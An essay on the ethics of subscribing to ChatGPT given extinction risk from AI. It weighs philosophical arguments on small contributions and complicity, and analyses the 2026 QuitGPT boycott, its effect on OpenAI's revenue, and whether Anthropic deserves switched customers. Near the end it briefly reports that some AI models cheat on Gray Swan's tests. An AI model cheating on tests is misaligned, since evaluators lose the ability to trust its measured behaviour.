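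A chicken purchase affects the farm only through shops, wholesalers and processing plants. OpenAI receives a subscriber's money almost directly, so a light user certainly adds about $15 a month to its cash, with no threshold to cross. Thresholds and slack matter at the next step, when managers decide what to do with the money.

OpenAI's $130 billion in reserves could work like Richard's spare shirts. If managers have fixed the research budget and won't revisit it until the reserves run low, another $15 changes nothing for now. But the reserves could also work like the wasteful shop's surplus. If managers want to keep two years' worth of cash and spend the rest, they will spend each extra dollar even if the reserves are huge.

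Orders for computing power are more like the crates of chicken. Suppose OpenAI buys another $1 billion of research computing each time its yearly revenue grows by $10 billion. A $240 subscription has about a 1 in 42 million chance of triggering the purchase, so it adds $24 to research computing on average. A company that put 10 cents of every extra dollar into research computing would also spend $24. To estimate her average effect, the subscriber therefore doesn't need to know whether OpenAI expands in jumps or smoothly, as long as she can't tell when the next jump is due.

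OpenAI's revenue recently fell about 20% short of the company's own expectations. If its planners can be that wrong, an outsider probably can't be confident that revenue is well away from every point at which they would change their plans.

Some philosophers worry about harms so gradual that there may be no threshold at all. In one of Kagan's examples, a thousand people each control a switch on a torture machine, and no single switch raises the current enough for the victim to feel it. Kagan argues that this is impossible, because if the victim reports no pain with every switch off and terrible pain with every switch on, his answer must change somewhere in between. Whether or not this argument works for pain, extinction doesn't come in imperceptible degrees. Researchers either finish a crucial piece of safety work in time or they don't, so a model that arrives slightly earlier could in principle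 arrive before they finish.

The small size of a subscription is therefore a poor excuse for buying one. A good excuse would be that the money doesn't increase research spending at all, and Brendan Long's main argument is of this kind. He thinks OpenAI could replace a billion dollars of revenue by selling stock. That is about what four million people pay in total for a year of ChatGPT Plus. If he is right, even their combined subscriptions add nothing to research.

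But his exception for a coalition big enough to matter creates a problem. Suppose ten million cancellations would cut research by $500 million, an average of $50 each. Someone who can't predict how many others will cancel should estimate her own expected effect at around $50, unless she has good reason to think the number of cancellations will stay far from the point where OpenAI reacts.

### Acts that do harm together

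On a more troubling reading of Long's argument, if customers' money and investors' money would each be enough to pay for the next model, both groups can truthfully say that their paying changes nothing.

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) describes two people who shoot a man at the same moment, when either bullet alone would have killed him. Neither shooter changes the outcome, but it would be absurd to conclude that neither did anything wrong. Parfit proposes that an act that does no harm by itself can still be wrong if it is one of a group of acts that together cause harm. On this view, customers and investors could both act wrongly by funding a dangerous model that either group would have paid for alone.

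Parfit rejected the view that each person is responsible for a share of the total. He imagined four people whose combined weight is just enough to work a lift that will save a hundred miners. If a fifth joins them, her equal share of the rescue is twenty lives. But the four would have saved all the miners without her, and she could have been saving ten other people elsewhere. By the same reasoning, a subscriber can't calculate the harm she does by dividing the harm from OpenAI's models by the number of its customers.

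Parfit later gave up the proposal, writing in the 1988 draft that "the mistake was mine" and that nobody ever needs to appeal to the effects of what people do together. His reason was that only individuals make decisions. He argued that it may be true that "we" acted wrongly, but this doesn't tell any one person what to do, and only individuals can deserve blame. In his view, each person should choose the act with the best expected results.

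This still implies that the shooters act wrongly in most realistic cases, because a gunman can rarely be sure that the other one will hit. A subscriber can't be sure that investors would replace her money either, especially now that OpenAI is struggling to raise $20 billion. So the case against her doesn't have to appeal to sets of acts, but it again depends on how likely her payment is to make a difference.

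### Complicity

The philosopher Christopher Kutz thinks people can be accountable for a harm regardless of how much difference they made to it. *Christopher Kutz on Complicity* describes his example of the airmen who took part in the firebombing of Dresden. An airman might truthfully say he had no effect on the number of people killed. But he has a lasting moral connection to their deaths that someone at home in Iowa doesn't have, and there would be something wrong with him if he didn't care.

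For Kutz, participating means intending to do one's part in a joint project. The airmen had that intention. A woman who pays for help with her reports doesn't intend to do her part in building more powerful AI, and might be pleased if OpenAI never built another model. Kutz's principle therefore applies much better to OpenAI's engineers than to its customers.

Lawson (2013) would extend the principle to people who participate knowingly, whether or not they share the group's aim. This could include a subscriber who has read about AI risk and knows where some of her money may go, but also anyone who uses Google's search engine knowing that its profits help to pay for Gemini. If so, the principle needs a way to distinguish serious from trivial involvement, and the obvious way is to ask how much the person contributes.

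Budolfson argues that if a purchase has no effect, the charge of complicity is also weaker. In his view, if buying a chicken can't be expected to change a farm's revenue, the buyer hasn't supported the farm. The argument is less convincing for AI companies, which receive most of what a customer pays. But it may apply to a heavy user, who supports OpenAI mainly by adding to its sales figures.

*Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance* (Nefsky, 2023) raises a further objection. Two starving hikers are standing by a vending machine that sells granola bars for $4 and gives no change. One passer-by puts in $5 and another $10, which buys three bars. A third has only a quarter. Adding it would make her a participant in some sense, but it wouldn't buy any more food, and Nefsky sees no moral reason to add it. Participation seems to matter only when people assume that it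 helps. If $20 adds nothing to AI research, calling the payment participation doesn't explain what is wrong with it.

Even if paying expresses approval of OpenAI, that isn't much of a reason to cancel. The subscriber could make up for it by, for example, criticising the company in public while keeping her plan.

### Helping without making a difference

Nefsky's own solution is that an act can help bring about a result even if the result would have been the same without it. In *The Problem of Collective Impact*, Nefsky (2016) gives the example of a Hillary Clinton voter who doesn't imagine that Clinton will win by one vote, but thinks of her own vote as real progress towards a victory. Nefsky thinks the voter is right, and that this gives her a reason to vote.

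The reason to give or withhold a small contribution is strongest while the outcome is still open. In Nefsky's example, adapted from Parfit, ten thousand people can each pour a pint of water into a cart for ten thousand thirsty men in the desert. Each pint gives each man only a drop, but together the pints relieve the men's suffering. If Bill Gates had set up a machine that would fill the cart anyway, there would be much less reason to add a pint. OpenAI's research budget for the coming months may be nearly settled, but its budget for 2028 is still open. On Nefsky's view, a subscriber's payment could help bring about the later models even if they would arrive on the same day without it.

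This doesn't mean she must never subscribe. Nefsky thinks the duty is imperfect, meaning that people have to hold back often enough, but not on every occasion. A drive on a sunny Sunday needn't be wrong, even if the driver has a duty to drive less. Someone might likewise pay for one month to finish a large project and use the free version for the rest of the year. One LessWrong commenter paid for a single month and advised others to set a deadline.

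The view fits how many conscientious people behave, but it is hard to say how much is enough. Fanciullo's *What Is the Point of Helping?* objects to Nefsky's solution. A sceptic can also ask why helping matters if everything would go the same without the help. That question does not arise for a payment that has some chance of changing the outcome, as a subscription probably does.

### Integrity, meat and the restaurant

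Some people would refuse to pay OpenAI even if they were certain that refusing would make no difference. The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a chemist, George, who could take a job in chemical weapons research. If George turns it down, someone with fewer scruples will take it, so his refusal won't reduce the harm and may increase it. Nefsky notes that many people still think he has a strong reason to refuse.

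George's job would make him spend his working life on something he abhors. Subscribing is a much smaller commitment, because a person can use ChatGPT to write reports without making OpenAI's goals her own. Integrity is therefore a better argument against working for OpenAI than against paying it. The argument against paying is stronger for someone who has spent years campaigning to stop the company. But it depends on what a person already cares about, so it can't show that everyone should cancel.

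People in the forum debates frequently compared themselves to vegetarians, who often combine arguments about integrity and effects. One LessWrong member had decided not to use ChatGPT or anything like it, but saw this as a moral life choice similar to going vegan and didn't want to press it on friends. Another had avoided meat for decades on the principle of not contributing to harm, whatever the impact, but thought AI was different. This commenter argued that keeping one's principles is worth little if everyone dies, so what matters is whether paying raises the risk.

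Two differences weaken the comparison with meat. A chicken has already suffered by the time someone buys it, whereas the catastrophe that worries the subscriber may never happen. A farm also has to raise another chicken to sell another, whereas OpenAI can serve a million more people with the same model. But the subscriber can't avoid the possible harm by choosing a kinder supplier, as someone who buys eggs might, because every leading company is building more capable models.

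Another LessWrong member felt disdain for chatbots but accepted that personal use would hardly matter, and asked whether the disdain was justified. The member imagined that someone had killed your family, escaped punishment and now ran the best restaurant in town. Most people wouldn't eat there, even if refusing did no good.

Thomas Kwa replied that using chatbots and feeling fine about it was a "no-brainer". Chatbots raised his productivity by several percentage points, and more than a billion people used them. He thought a boycott was far from the best way to help the world. He said the restaurant comparison failed because OpenAI had acted recklessly but without malice. The original poster answered that most people would also avoid the restaurant if its owner had recklessly killed their family.

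That answer seems right, but the comparison has a bigger problem. The owner has already killed the family, and eating there would be disloyal to them. OpenAI hasn't caused human extinction and may never do so. A closer comparison would be a restaurant whose owner stores explosives in the cellar and might use the profits to buy more. A neighbour would have good reason to eat elsewhere, but mainly because of what the owner might do with the money. The original story shows that people can have reasons to refuse that don't depend on consequences, but not that those reasons apply to a company that has put people at risk without yet killing them.

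### Whether refusing makes a campaigner more credible

On the Effective Altruism Forum, one writer suggested that people who warn about AI would be more persuasive if they gave something up themselves. If a friend asked whether they had signed up for the new ChatGPT, answering "no" would be a natural way to start explaining the danger. The writer pointed out that animal rights activists usually don't eat meat and that some climate activists don't fly.

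Norcross similarly argues that someone who gives up meat sets an example and strengthens solidarity among people trying to change the law. Cancelling a subscription could have the same kinds of effects, and these could easily matter more than the $15 a month. If a campaigner's cancellation led two friends to cancel as well, OpenAI would lose three times as much money as it would from hers alone.

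But these effects depend on other people knowing about the refusal, so they give a private person who never mentions AI much less reason to refuse. Refusing could also make a campaigner less effective. If she hasn't used a recent model, she may misjudge what it can do, and an audience that finds chatbots useful may take her refusal as a sign she is out of touch. The Forum writer also worried that talk of personal boycotts could distract from lobbying and research. Nobody in these threads offered evidence about which effect is larger.

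### What the user gains

The time a subscriber saves is a moral reason to subscribe as well as a selfish one, because her life matters as much as anyone else's. If ChatGPT makes her 3% more productive over a 2,000-hour working year, she gains 60 hours, which she could spend with her children or on other work.

Whether 60 hours is enough depends on the estimate of harm. If a year's subscription causes 0.01 expected deaths, and each death costs 40 years of life, the expected loss is about 3,500 hours. The lowest estimate, about 0.0002 deaths, gives 70 hours. So using a paid chatbot isn't an obvious choice for someone who accepts that a year's acceleration adds a full percentage point of extinction risk, but it nearly is for someone who thinks the added risk is a hundredth of that, or that the pass-through is zero. A donation might also cancel the harm for much less than 60 hours of her time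 is worth.

People who work on AI safety have a stronger case for subscribing. If a safety researcher costs $100,000 a year to employ and a subscription makes her 2% more productive, her employer gets another $2,000 worth of research a year, more than eight times the largest yearly donation anyone has suggested as an offset. This assumes that her research reduces the danger and doesn't also help companies build stronger models. One commenter found GPT-4 valuable while considering a move into AI safety, but that is a weaker justification because many people who consider such a move never make it.

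Another of Nefsky's examples fits the researcher's situation well. Two villains are raising the water in a canal to drown a man who can't swim, and a bystander gets in to save him. Her body raises the water slightly, but too little to affect him. It would be silly to accuse her of joining in the drowning. If a researcher's $20 did make dangerous AI slightly more likely, she would have to weigh that against the harm her research could help prevent, but she would still have a good reason to subscribe.

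Both she and the ordinary subscriber should count only the benefit the paid plan adds over the alternatives. A light user could often stay within the free version's limits, so the upgrade may give them very little, although OpenAI keeps most of what they pay. Someone who runs coding agents all day gains far more from the same plan, and OpenAI probably has nothing left from their payment after covering its costs.

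## What happens when many people cancel or switch

Brendan Long said he might change his mind about his $20 subscription if he belonged to a coalition large enough for its boycott to matter. QuitGPT, the 2026 campaign against ChatGPT, is the largest attempt so far to build such a coalition. Most of its supporters were angry about something other than the risk of catastrophe, so it is an imperfect test of a boycott by people who fear one.

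### From 17,000 pledges to four million actions

The QuitGPT campaign took off in February 2026. A month earlier, public records had shown that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had each given $12.5 million to MAGA Inc., a fund that supports President Trump. TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott* reports that other people joined because ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency, screens résumés with a tool that runs on an OpenAI model. By then, more than 17,000 people had said on the campaign's website that they had cancelled or would cancel.

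At that time QuitGPT also objected to advertisements, environmental damage and users' emotional dependence on chatbots. Its complaint most closely related to catastrophic risk was that employees had left OpenAI over its leaders' recklessness. The organizers have since said they are "not an anti-AI movement".

On 27 February Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Within hours, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the military's classified network. QuitGPT soon claimed 1.5 million actions, then 2.5 million, and four million by June, according to Caswell (2026), in *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT*.

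Few of these actions were cancellations. The counter also included anyone who had shared the campaign on social media or joined on its website, and Caswell's June figure drew on app usage data too. In a sympathetic MediaPost column, *#QuitGPT Is A Real Protest*, the writer misread the total and described herself as one of 1.5 million people who had cancelled a paid plan. But in *Raving Against the Machine*, an interview with the nonprofit Psst.org, the organizers said they had directly caused just over 200,000 cancellations. Nobody has verified that number either, and the organizers have an incentive to choose a high one.

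A few supporters did worry about extinction. Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine* describes a protest of about three dozen people outside OpenAI's headquarters on 3 March. One of them was David Krueger, a computer science professor who thinks AI could kill everyone. Others talked about billionaires, data centres or surveillance, and most of the people the reporter met used AI regularly.

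### What happened to the apps

The best measurements come from Sensor Tower, a firm that tracks mobile apps. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) reports that American deletions of the ChatGPT app rose 295% on Saturday 28 February from the day before. New American downloads fell 13% that day, and one-star reviews rose 775%. Claude became the most downloaded free iPhone app in the United States, up from 124th a month earlier.

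The change was smaller than these percentages suggest. ChatGPT's daily users in the US fell 13% on the Saturday, but by Sunday they were only 2% below the previous Monday. Worldwide, daily use rose 3% on the Monday after the deal. ChatGPT's mobile audience was still about 60 times as large as Claude's. Deleting an app also doesn't cancel a subscription, and most ChatGPT users don't have one.

The boycott did not cause all of Claude's rise. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott*, notes that Claude had been among the ten most downloaded apps since Anthropic's Super Bowl advertisements, which mocked OpenAI for putting ads in ChatGPT. American downloads of Claude then rose 37% on the Friday that Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, while ChatGPT's downloads rose 14%. Some new customers seem to have come because they admired Anthropic,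 whether or not they had heard of QuitGPT.

Evidence about paying customers is scarcer. YipitData's *ChatGPT Subscribers Paying for Claude Had Lower Retention* uses emailed receipts to follow Americans who were paying for ChatGPT at the end of December 2025. Six months later, 80.4% of the 40,857 who had paid only for ChatGPT were still paying for it. Of the 2,439 who had also paid for Claude, 72.5% were still paying for ChatGPT. About a quarter of those who had paid for both had kept only Claude, and 5% had kept only ChatGPT.

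Four in five ChatGPT subscribers stayed throughout the campaign's busiest period. The firm gives no figure for an earlier half-year, so it is impossible to tell whether the boycott increased the number who left. People who already paid for two chatbots could also compare them more easily than most, and many may simply have preferred Claude.

### The size of a million cancellations

Khan (2026) estimates in *OpenAI Reports 900M Weekly ChatGPT Users, 50M Subscribers, 9M Paying Business Users* that the number of consumers paying for ChatGPT rose from about 35 million in July 2025 to 50 million in February 2026. That is an average increase of about 433,000 a week. At that pace, OpenAI would replace 200,000 lost subscribers in just over three days and a million in just over two weeks.

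If a million people cancel a $20 plan, OpenAI loses $240 million a year, or about 0.5% of its annualized revenue of $50 billion. QuitGPT claims 200,000 cancellations, which would cost OpenAI $48 million a year, or 0.1%. Alberto calls the campaign's effect on revenue "a rounding error" in *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?* He estimated that if 10 million users left in protest and 5% of them had been paying, OpenAI would lose about $10 million a month. Over a year, that comes to 0.4% of the $30 billion OpenAI then hoped to earn in 2026.

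The same cancellations can be converted into a delay, using the earlier estimate that a year's subscription makes later models arrive 0.004 seconds sooner. The last column uses the most extreme assumptions, under which a year's subscription makes them arrive almost a fifth of a second sooner.

| $20 plans cancelled for a year | Lost revenue | Share of $50 billion | Delay to later models | Delay on extreme assumptions |
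| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 200,000 | $48 million | 0.1% | 13 minutes | 10.5 hours |
| 1 million | $240 million | 0.5% | 1 hour | 2.2 days |
| 10 million | $2.4 billion | 4.8% | 10.5 hours | 22 days |
| 50 million | $12 billion | 24% | 2.2 days | 110 days |

The delay in the bottom row of the fourth column is probably too short, because investors would panic if OpenAI lost a quarter of its revenue, and the company would then lose much more than the subscription revenue. All the rows are based on the assumption that nobody who cancels pays another AI company instead.

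If a year's delay would lower the risk of extinction by one percentage point, the hour's delay from a million people cancelling or switching would save roughly 10,000 lives in expectation. That is before subtracting the people who would die because new medicine arrived later. Whether a boycott is worth the trouble depends on what else its organizers could do with their time.

QuitGPT's organizers say their 200,000 cancellations lowered OpenAI's market value by $1.5 billion. OpenAI's shares don't trade on a stock exchange, so nobody could have observed such a fall. The figure is 31 times the lost revenue, so the organizers seem to have multiplied that revenue by something like the ratio of OpenAI's total value to its total revenue. As with a single subscription, that ratio probably exaggerates the effect.

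The boycott had no visible effect on OpenAI's quarterly revenue, which rose from $5.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $6.7 billion in the second, according to Sacra's *OpenAI*, and to $10 billion in the third. The company did miss its own revenue target for the first quarter, and the rate at which subscribers were leaving caused concern. The Decoder's *OpenAI misses revenue targets as Anthropic and Google close in* attributes the miss mainly to competition from Gemini and Claude. The boycott may have helped Claude compete, but ChatGPT's share of American chatbot app use had already fallen from 69% to 45% in the year before the boycott became well known.

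### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI changed its Pentagon agreement within days. On Monday 2 March, Sam Altman told staff that the company "shouldn't have rushed" the deal, which had "looked opportunistic and sloppy". Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he had approached the Pentagon to rework the contract. The new wording ruled out intentional surveillance of Americans, including with personal data the government buys from commercial brokers. The original contract had mentioned only "private information", which might have allowed the use of purchased location records.

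The two sides had not yet signed this wording when Axios saw it. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it a significant improvement in how the deal handled surveillance but noted that it did not address autonomous weapons, according to Nolan (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon*. Other lawyers doubted that anyone could enforce it.

Altman acted three days after the deal, before a wave of cancellations could have had much effect on OpenAI's income, so lost sales probably don't explain his decision. Bad publicity and pressure from OpenAI's own staff are better explanations. Many of the staff had signed an open letter supporting Anthropic, and one research scientist wrote publicly that he didn't think the deal "was worth it". Resignations would hurt a company that competes for a few thousand researchers more than losing the same number of $20 customers.

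This fits research on earlier boycotts. The sociologist Brayden King studied boycotts that American newspapers covered between 1990 and 2005, and found that press attention and the threat to a company's reputation mattered more than lost sales in making companies give way. His sample leaves out boycotts that the newspapers ignored, so it can't show how often an ordinary boycott succeeds. His findings do suggest that the number of people who cancel is a poor measure of a campaign's power, and that a small campaign with press coverage may achieve more than a much larger one without it.

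The woman with the upgrade offer might therefore contribute more by telling a reporter or an OpenAI employee why she objects to the company than by quietly refusing to pay. She could tell them whether or not she subscribes.

It is much less clear that publicity could make OpenAI slow down. Changing the wording of a contract worth up to $200 million cost the company little, whereas delaying a new model by six months could cost it billions and put it behind its competitors. QuitGPT's organizers want OpenAI's executives to stop donating to Trump and to the industry's political funds, and the company to refuse work on mass surveillance and lethal autonomous weapons. They didn't ask for a delay, so OpenAI could agree to all of their demands and still train its next model on schedule.

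Of the campaign's demands, the one about political funds is most relevant to catastrophic risk. According to the campaign, OpenAI is the top spender behind a fund of more than $125 million used to attack politicians who try to regulate AI. If a boycott stopped that spending and stricter laws followed, the boycott could improve safety more through those laws than through lost revenue, because the laws would bind every company.

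### Bregman's case for a single target

The historian Rutger Bregman argues in the Irish Examiner's *Quit ChatGPT now, your subscription is bankrolling authoritarianism* that successful boycotts are narrow and easy. He cites the Black residents of Montgomery, Alabama, who in 1955 chose one target, the city's buses, and stayed off them for 381 days. He also cites the successful boycotts of Nestlé in 1977 and of the beer Bud Light in 2023, whose customers could easily buy something else. He thinks #DeleteFacebook failed because people who left would have lost their photographs and contacts. He writes that cancelling ChatGPT takes ten seconds and that the alternatives are as good or better.

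Bregman also thinks OpenAI is unusually fragile. When he wrote, it expected to lose $14 billion in 2026 and had begun to sell advertisements, which Altman had once called a last resort. OpenAI has since found that investors will supply less money than it wanted, so this claim looks more accurate in December than it did in March.

An earlier, shorter version of Bregman's argument gave only the Montgomery example. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that one case proves little, and that Bregman had offered no evidence that the boycott did much to end segregation. The person who had shared the argument replied that activists generally accept the value of going after one winnable target. The commenter answered that activists have reasons to believe this whether or not it is true, but still thought that reducing OpenAI's revenue would be good for the world.

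The objection is sound, and the longer article only partly answers it. Montgomery desegregated its buses after the Supreme Court upheld a ruling against bus segregation, in a case that four Black women had brought during the boycott. Historians can't easily say what the boycott or the case would have achieved alone. The boycott also fits only half of Bregman's rule, because it was narrow but not easy, with people walking to work for more than a year. And Black passengers made up most of the bus company's customers, whereas a million people are 2% of ChatGPT's consumer subscribers. Two more successes and one or two failures, chosen by someone who supports the campaign, are not enough to establish a pattern.

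At about the same time, the marketing professor Scott Galloway started Resist and Unsubscribe, a campaign that asked people to leave ten technology companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and OpenAI, in protest at Trump's immigration policies. Lucy Atkinson, who studies public relations at the University of Texas at Austin, doubted that it would succeed, because these companies' products are part of so many daily activities and boycotts work best when people have alternatives.

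Galloway's website claimed $248 million in lost business by the end of February. Stoller (2026), in *Your spend as a ‘weapon’*, explains that the site calculates this figure from page views, assuming that 5% of visitors cancel two subscriptions each, and doesn't count actual cancellations. Galloway told her that most economic strikes fail, and that the companies were discussing his campaign in cafeterias and product meetings but not yet in boardrooms. Resist and Unsubscribe now recommends QuitGPT to people who will take only one action. That supports Bregman's view that a single target attracts more people, though both campaigns belong to the same circle of allies.

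Alberto tried to work out how many people a boycott needs. In a 2018 experiment by Damon Centola and colleagues, ten groups of 20 people each agreed on a convention, and members secretly working with the researchers then pushed for a new one. They failed when they made up less than 25% of a group, but at 25% the whole group changed. A quarter of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users would be 225 million people. As Alberto admits, the experiment was about social norms in small groups, and people may give up a product more readily. A boycott also doesn't need everyone to leave, since a company may change its conduct long before that, as OpenAI did in March.

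### Where the customers went

Good alternatives make it easier to boycott OpenAI, but they also make the boycott less useful to someone who fears AI in general, because customers can switch to another AI company, as Bud Light's former customers switched to other beers. QuitGPT recommends some small privacy-focused services, but it also recommends Claude and Gemini, whose makers are both trying to build more capable models than OpenAI's. Claude's revenue from subscriptions bought in its app rose 28% on 27 February and 25% the next day. Much of what OpenAI lost that weekend evidently went to Anthropic, its closest rival.

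The effect of such a switch on total spending depends on how each company responds to revenue:

change in capability spending = yearly payment × (pass-through at the new company − pass-through at the old one)

Suppose OpenAI would put 30 cents of an extra dollar into future models and Anthropic would put in 10. A customer who moves a $240-a-year subscription from ChatGPT to Claude lowers total investment in future models by $48 a year. If the figures are reversed, she raises it by $48. If they are equal, the total stays the same, but a different company does the research.

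In December 2026, a switch from ChatGPT to Claude probably lowers total investment in frontier AI slightly, because Anthropic has far more money than it needs this year, while OpenAI is struggling to raise $20 billion. A switch in March may have raised total investment, because Anthropic was short of computing power then and was about to order much more to keep up with its rapid growth. The people who switched in March couldn't have known this.

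How much a person uses the product can matter more than which company she switches to. A light user who switches takes about $15 a month from one company and gives a similar amount to the other. Someone who runs agents all day costs more to serve than she pays, so if she switches from OpenAI to Anthropic, OpenAI stops losing money on her and Anthropic starts, although she still adds to Anthropic's sales figures.

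People who pay for two chatbots and cancel one spend less on the industry overall, whichever one they cancel. In YipitData's group, about 30% of the people paying for both at the end of December were paying for only one by June. A worried subscriber with two plans can do more by canceling one than by trying to decide which company is worse.

In *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) calls on people to stop using the technology altogether, arguing that the companies admit to doing something dangerous without a plan for making it safe. He fears engineered pathogens and attacks on critical infrastructure, though he doesn't expect extinction, and he would lift the boycott once AI is reliable. His proposal avoids the problem of switching, since no money would go to a rival. But it is broad, and hard for anyone who depends on AI at work, so by Bregman's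 rule it should attract far fewer people.

### Whether Anthropic deserves the money

Even if total spending stays the same, moving it to a more careful company could make AI safer. Many of the people who switched in March wanted to reward Anthropic for turning down the Pentagon, and other companies now know that a refusal can bring in customers. But the refusal had little to do with catastrophic risk, and Anthropic's record on military work is mixed. Platformer notes that Claude was already helping to analyse data for American strikes on Iran, and that Anthropic had recently entered a Pentagon contest for drone swarms. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all gradually reversed earlier bans on military uses.

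Anthropic justifies being at the frontier by arguing that somebody will build very powerful AI whatever it does, so it would rather have developers who care about safety among the leaders than leave the field to those who care less. A leading company can study the most capable models before others do, and governments and rivals listen to it. Anthropic used some of this influence in June 2026 to call for the industry to have an "option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development", as the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* reports, and in November it delayed its own next model. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has given $1 million to Public First, a political fund that supports AI safety, according to Transformer's *Kimi K3 is no reason for China panic*.

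The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risk, published a statement on 18 November 2026 calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Anthropic's shares began trading the next day. The Next Web reported that the statement accuses Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and that its organizers also cite the pause commitments Anthropic dropped in February. The signatories include the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. The center's *AI Safety Newsletter* reported more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November.

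Earlier in the year, the Center for AI Safety had explained part of its reasoning in *AI Safety Newsletter #69*, which describes a vicious cycle in which companies loosen their commitments to keep up, which speeds up development and gives them a reason to loosen the commitments again. Some critics on the Effective Altruism Forum go further and argue that founding Anthropic to compete with OpenAI sped up AI so much that nothing the company did afterwards could make up for it.

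Statements by several people with inside knowledge support the critics. Fortune (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, after three years of research at OpenAI and Anthropic. He said both companies cared more about beating their competitors than about safety. Evan Hubinger, who still works at Anthropic, replied publicly that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. He thought the company was trying its best but didn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people).

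Anthropic's treatment of departing staff should also trouble customers who switched to it in 2024 because of OpenAI's exit contracts. A critic in the forum thread *What could be more topical on the EAF* says Anthropic put concealed non-disparagement clauses in its own severance agreements and dropped them only after the public criticism of OpenAI.

Comparisons of the two companies' safety work don't consistently favour Anthropic either. OpenAI ranks first in the Future of Life Institute's risk assessment category, partly because it works with a wide range of outside testers, and its newest models cheat less often than Anthropic's in Gray Swan's tests. In Anthropic's favour, OpenAI has not matched its delay, and laws have drawn on Anthropic's safety framework. A customer who cares more about how current models behave might choose OpenAI, while one who cares most about the pace of future models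 has more reason to choose Anthropic.

Anthropic's argument is stronger for someone who will pay a frontier company anyway than for someone who might pay none. The first person only has to believe that Anthropic is somewhat more careful than OpenAI, and she loses little if she is wrong. The second would be adding money to the race to build frontier AI, so she has to believe that Anthropic's influence does more good than its research does harm. Even some of Anthropic's researchers seem unsure about that. If she wants to spend $240 a year on making AI safer, she can do so much more directly by donating to a safety group.
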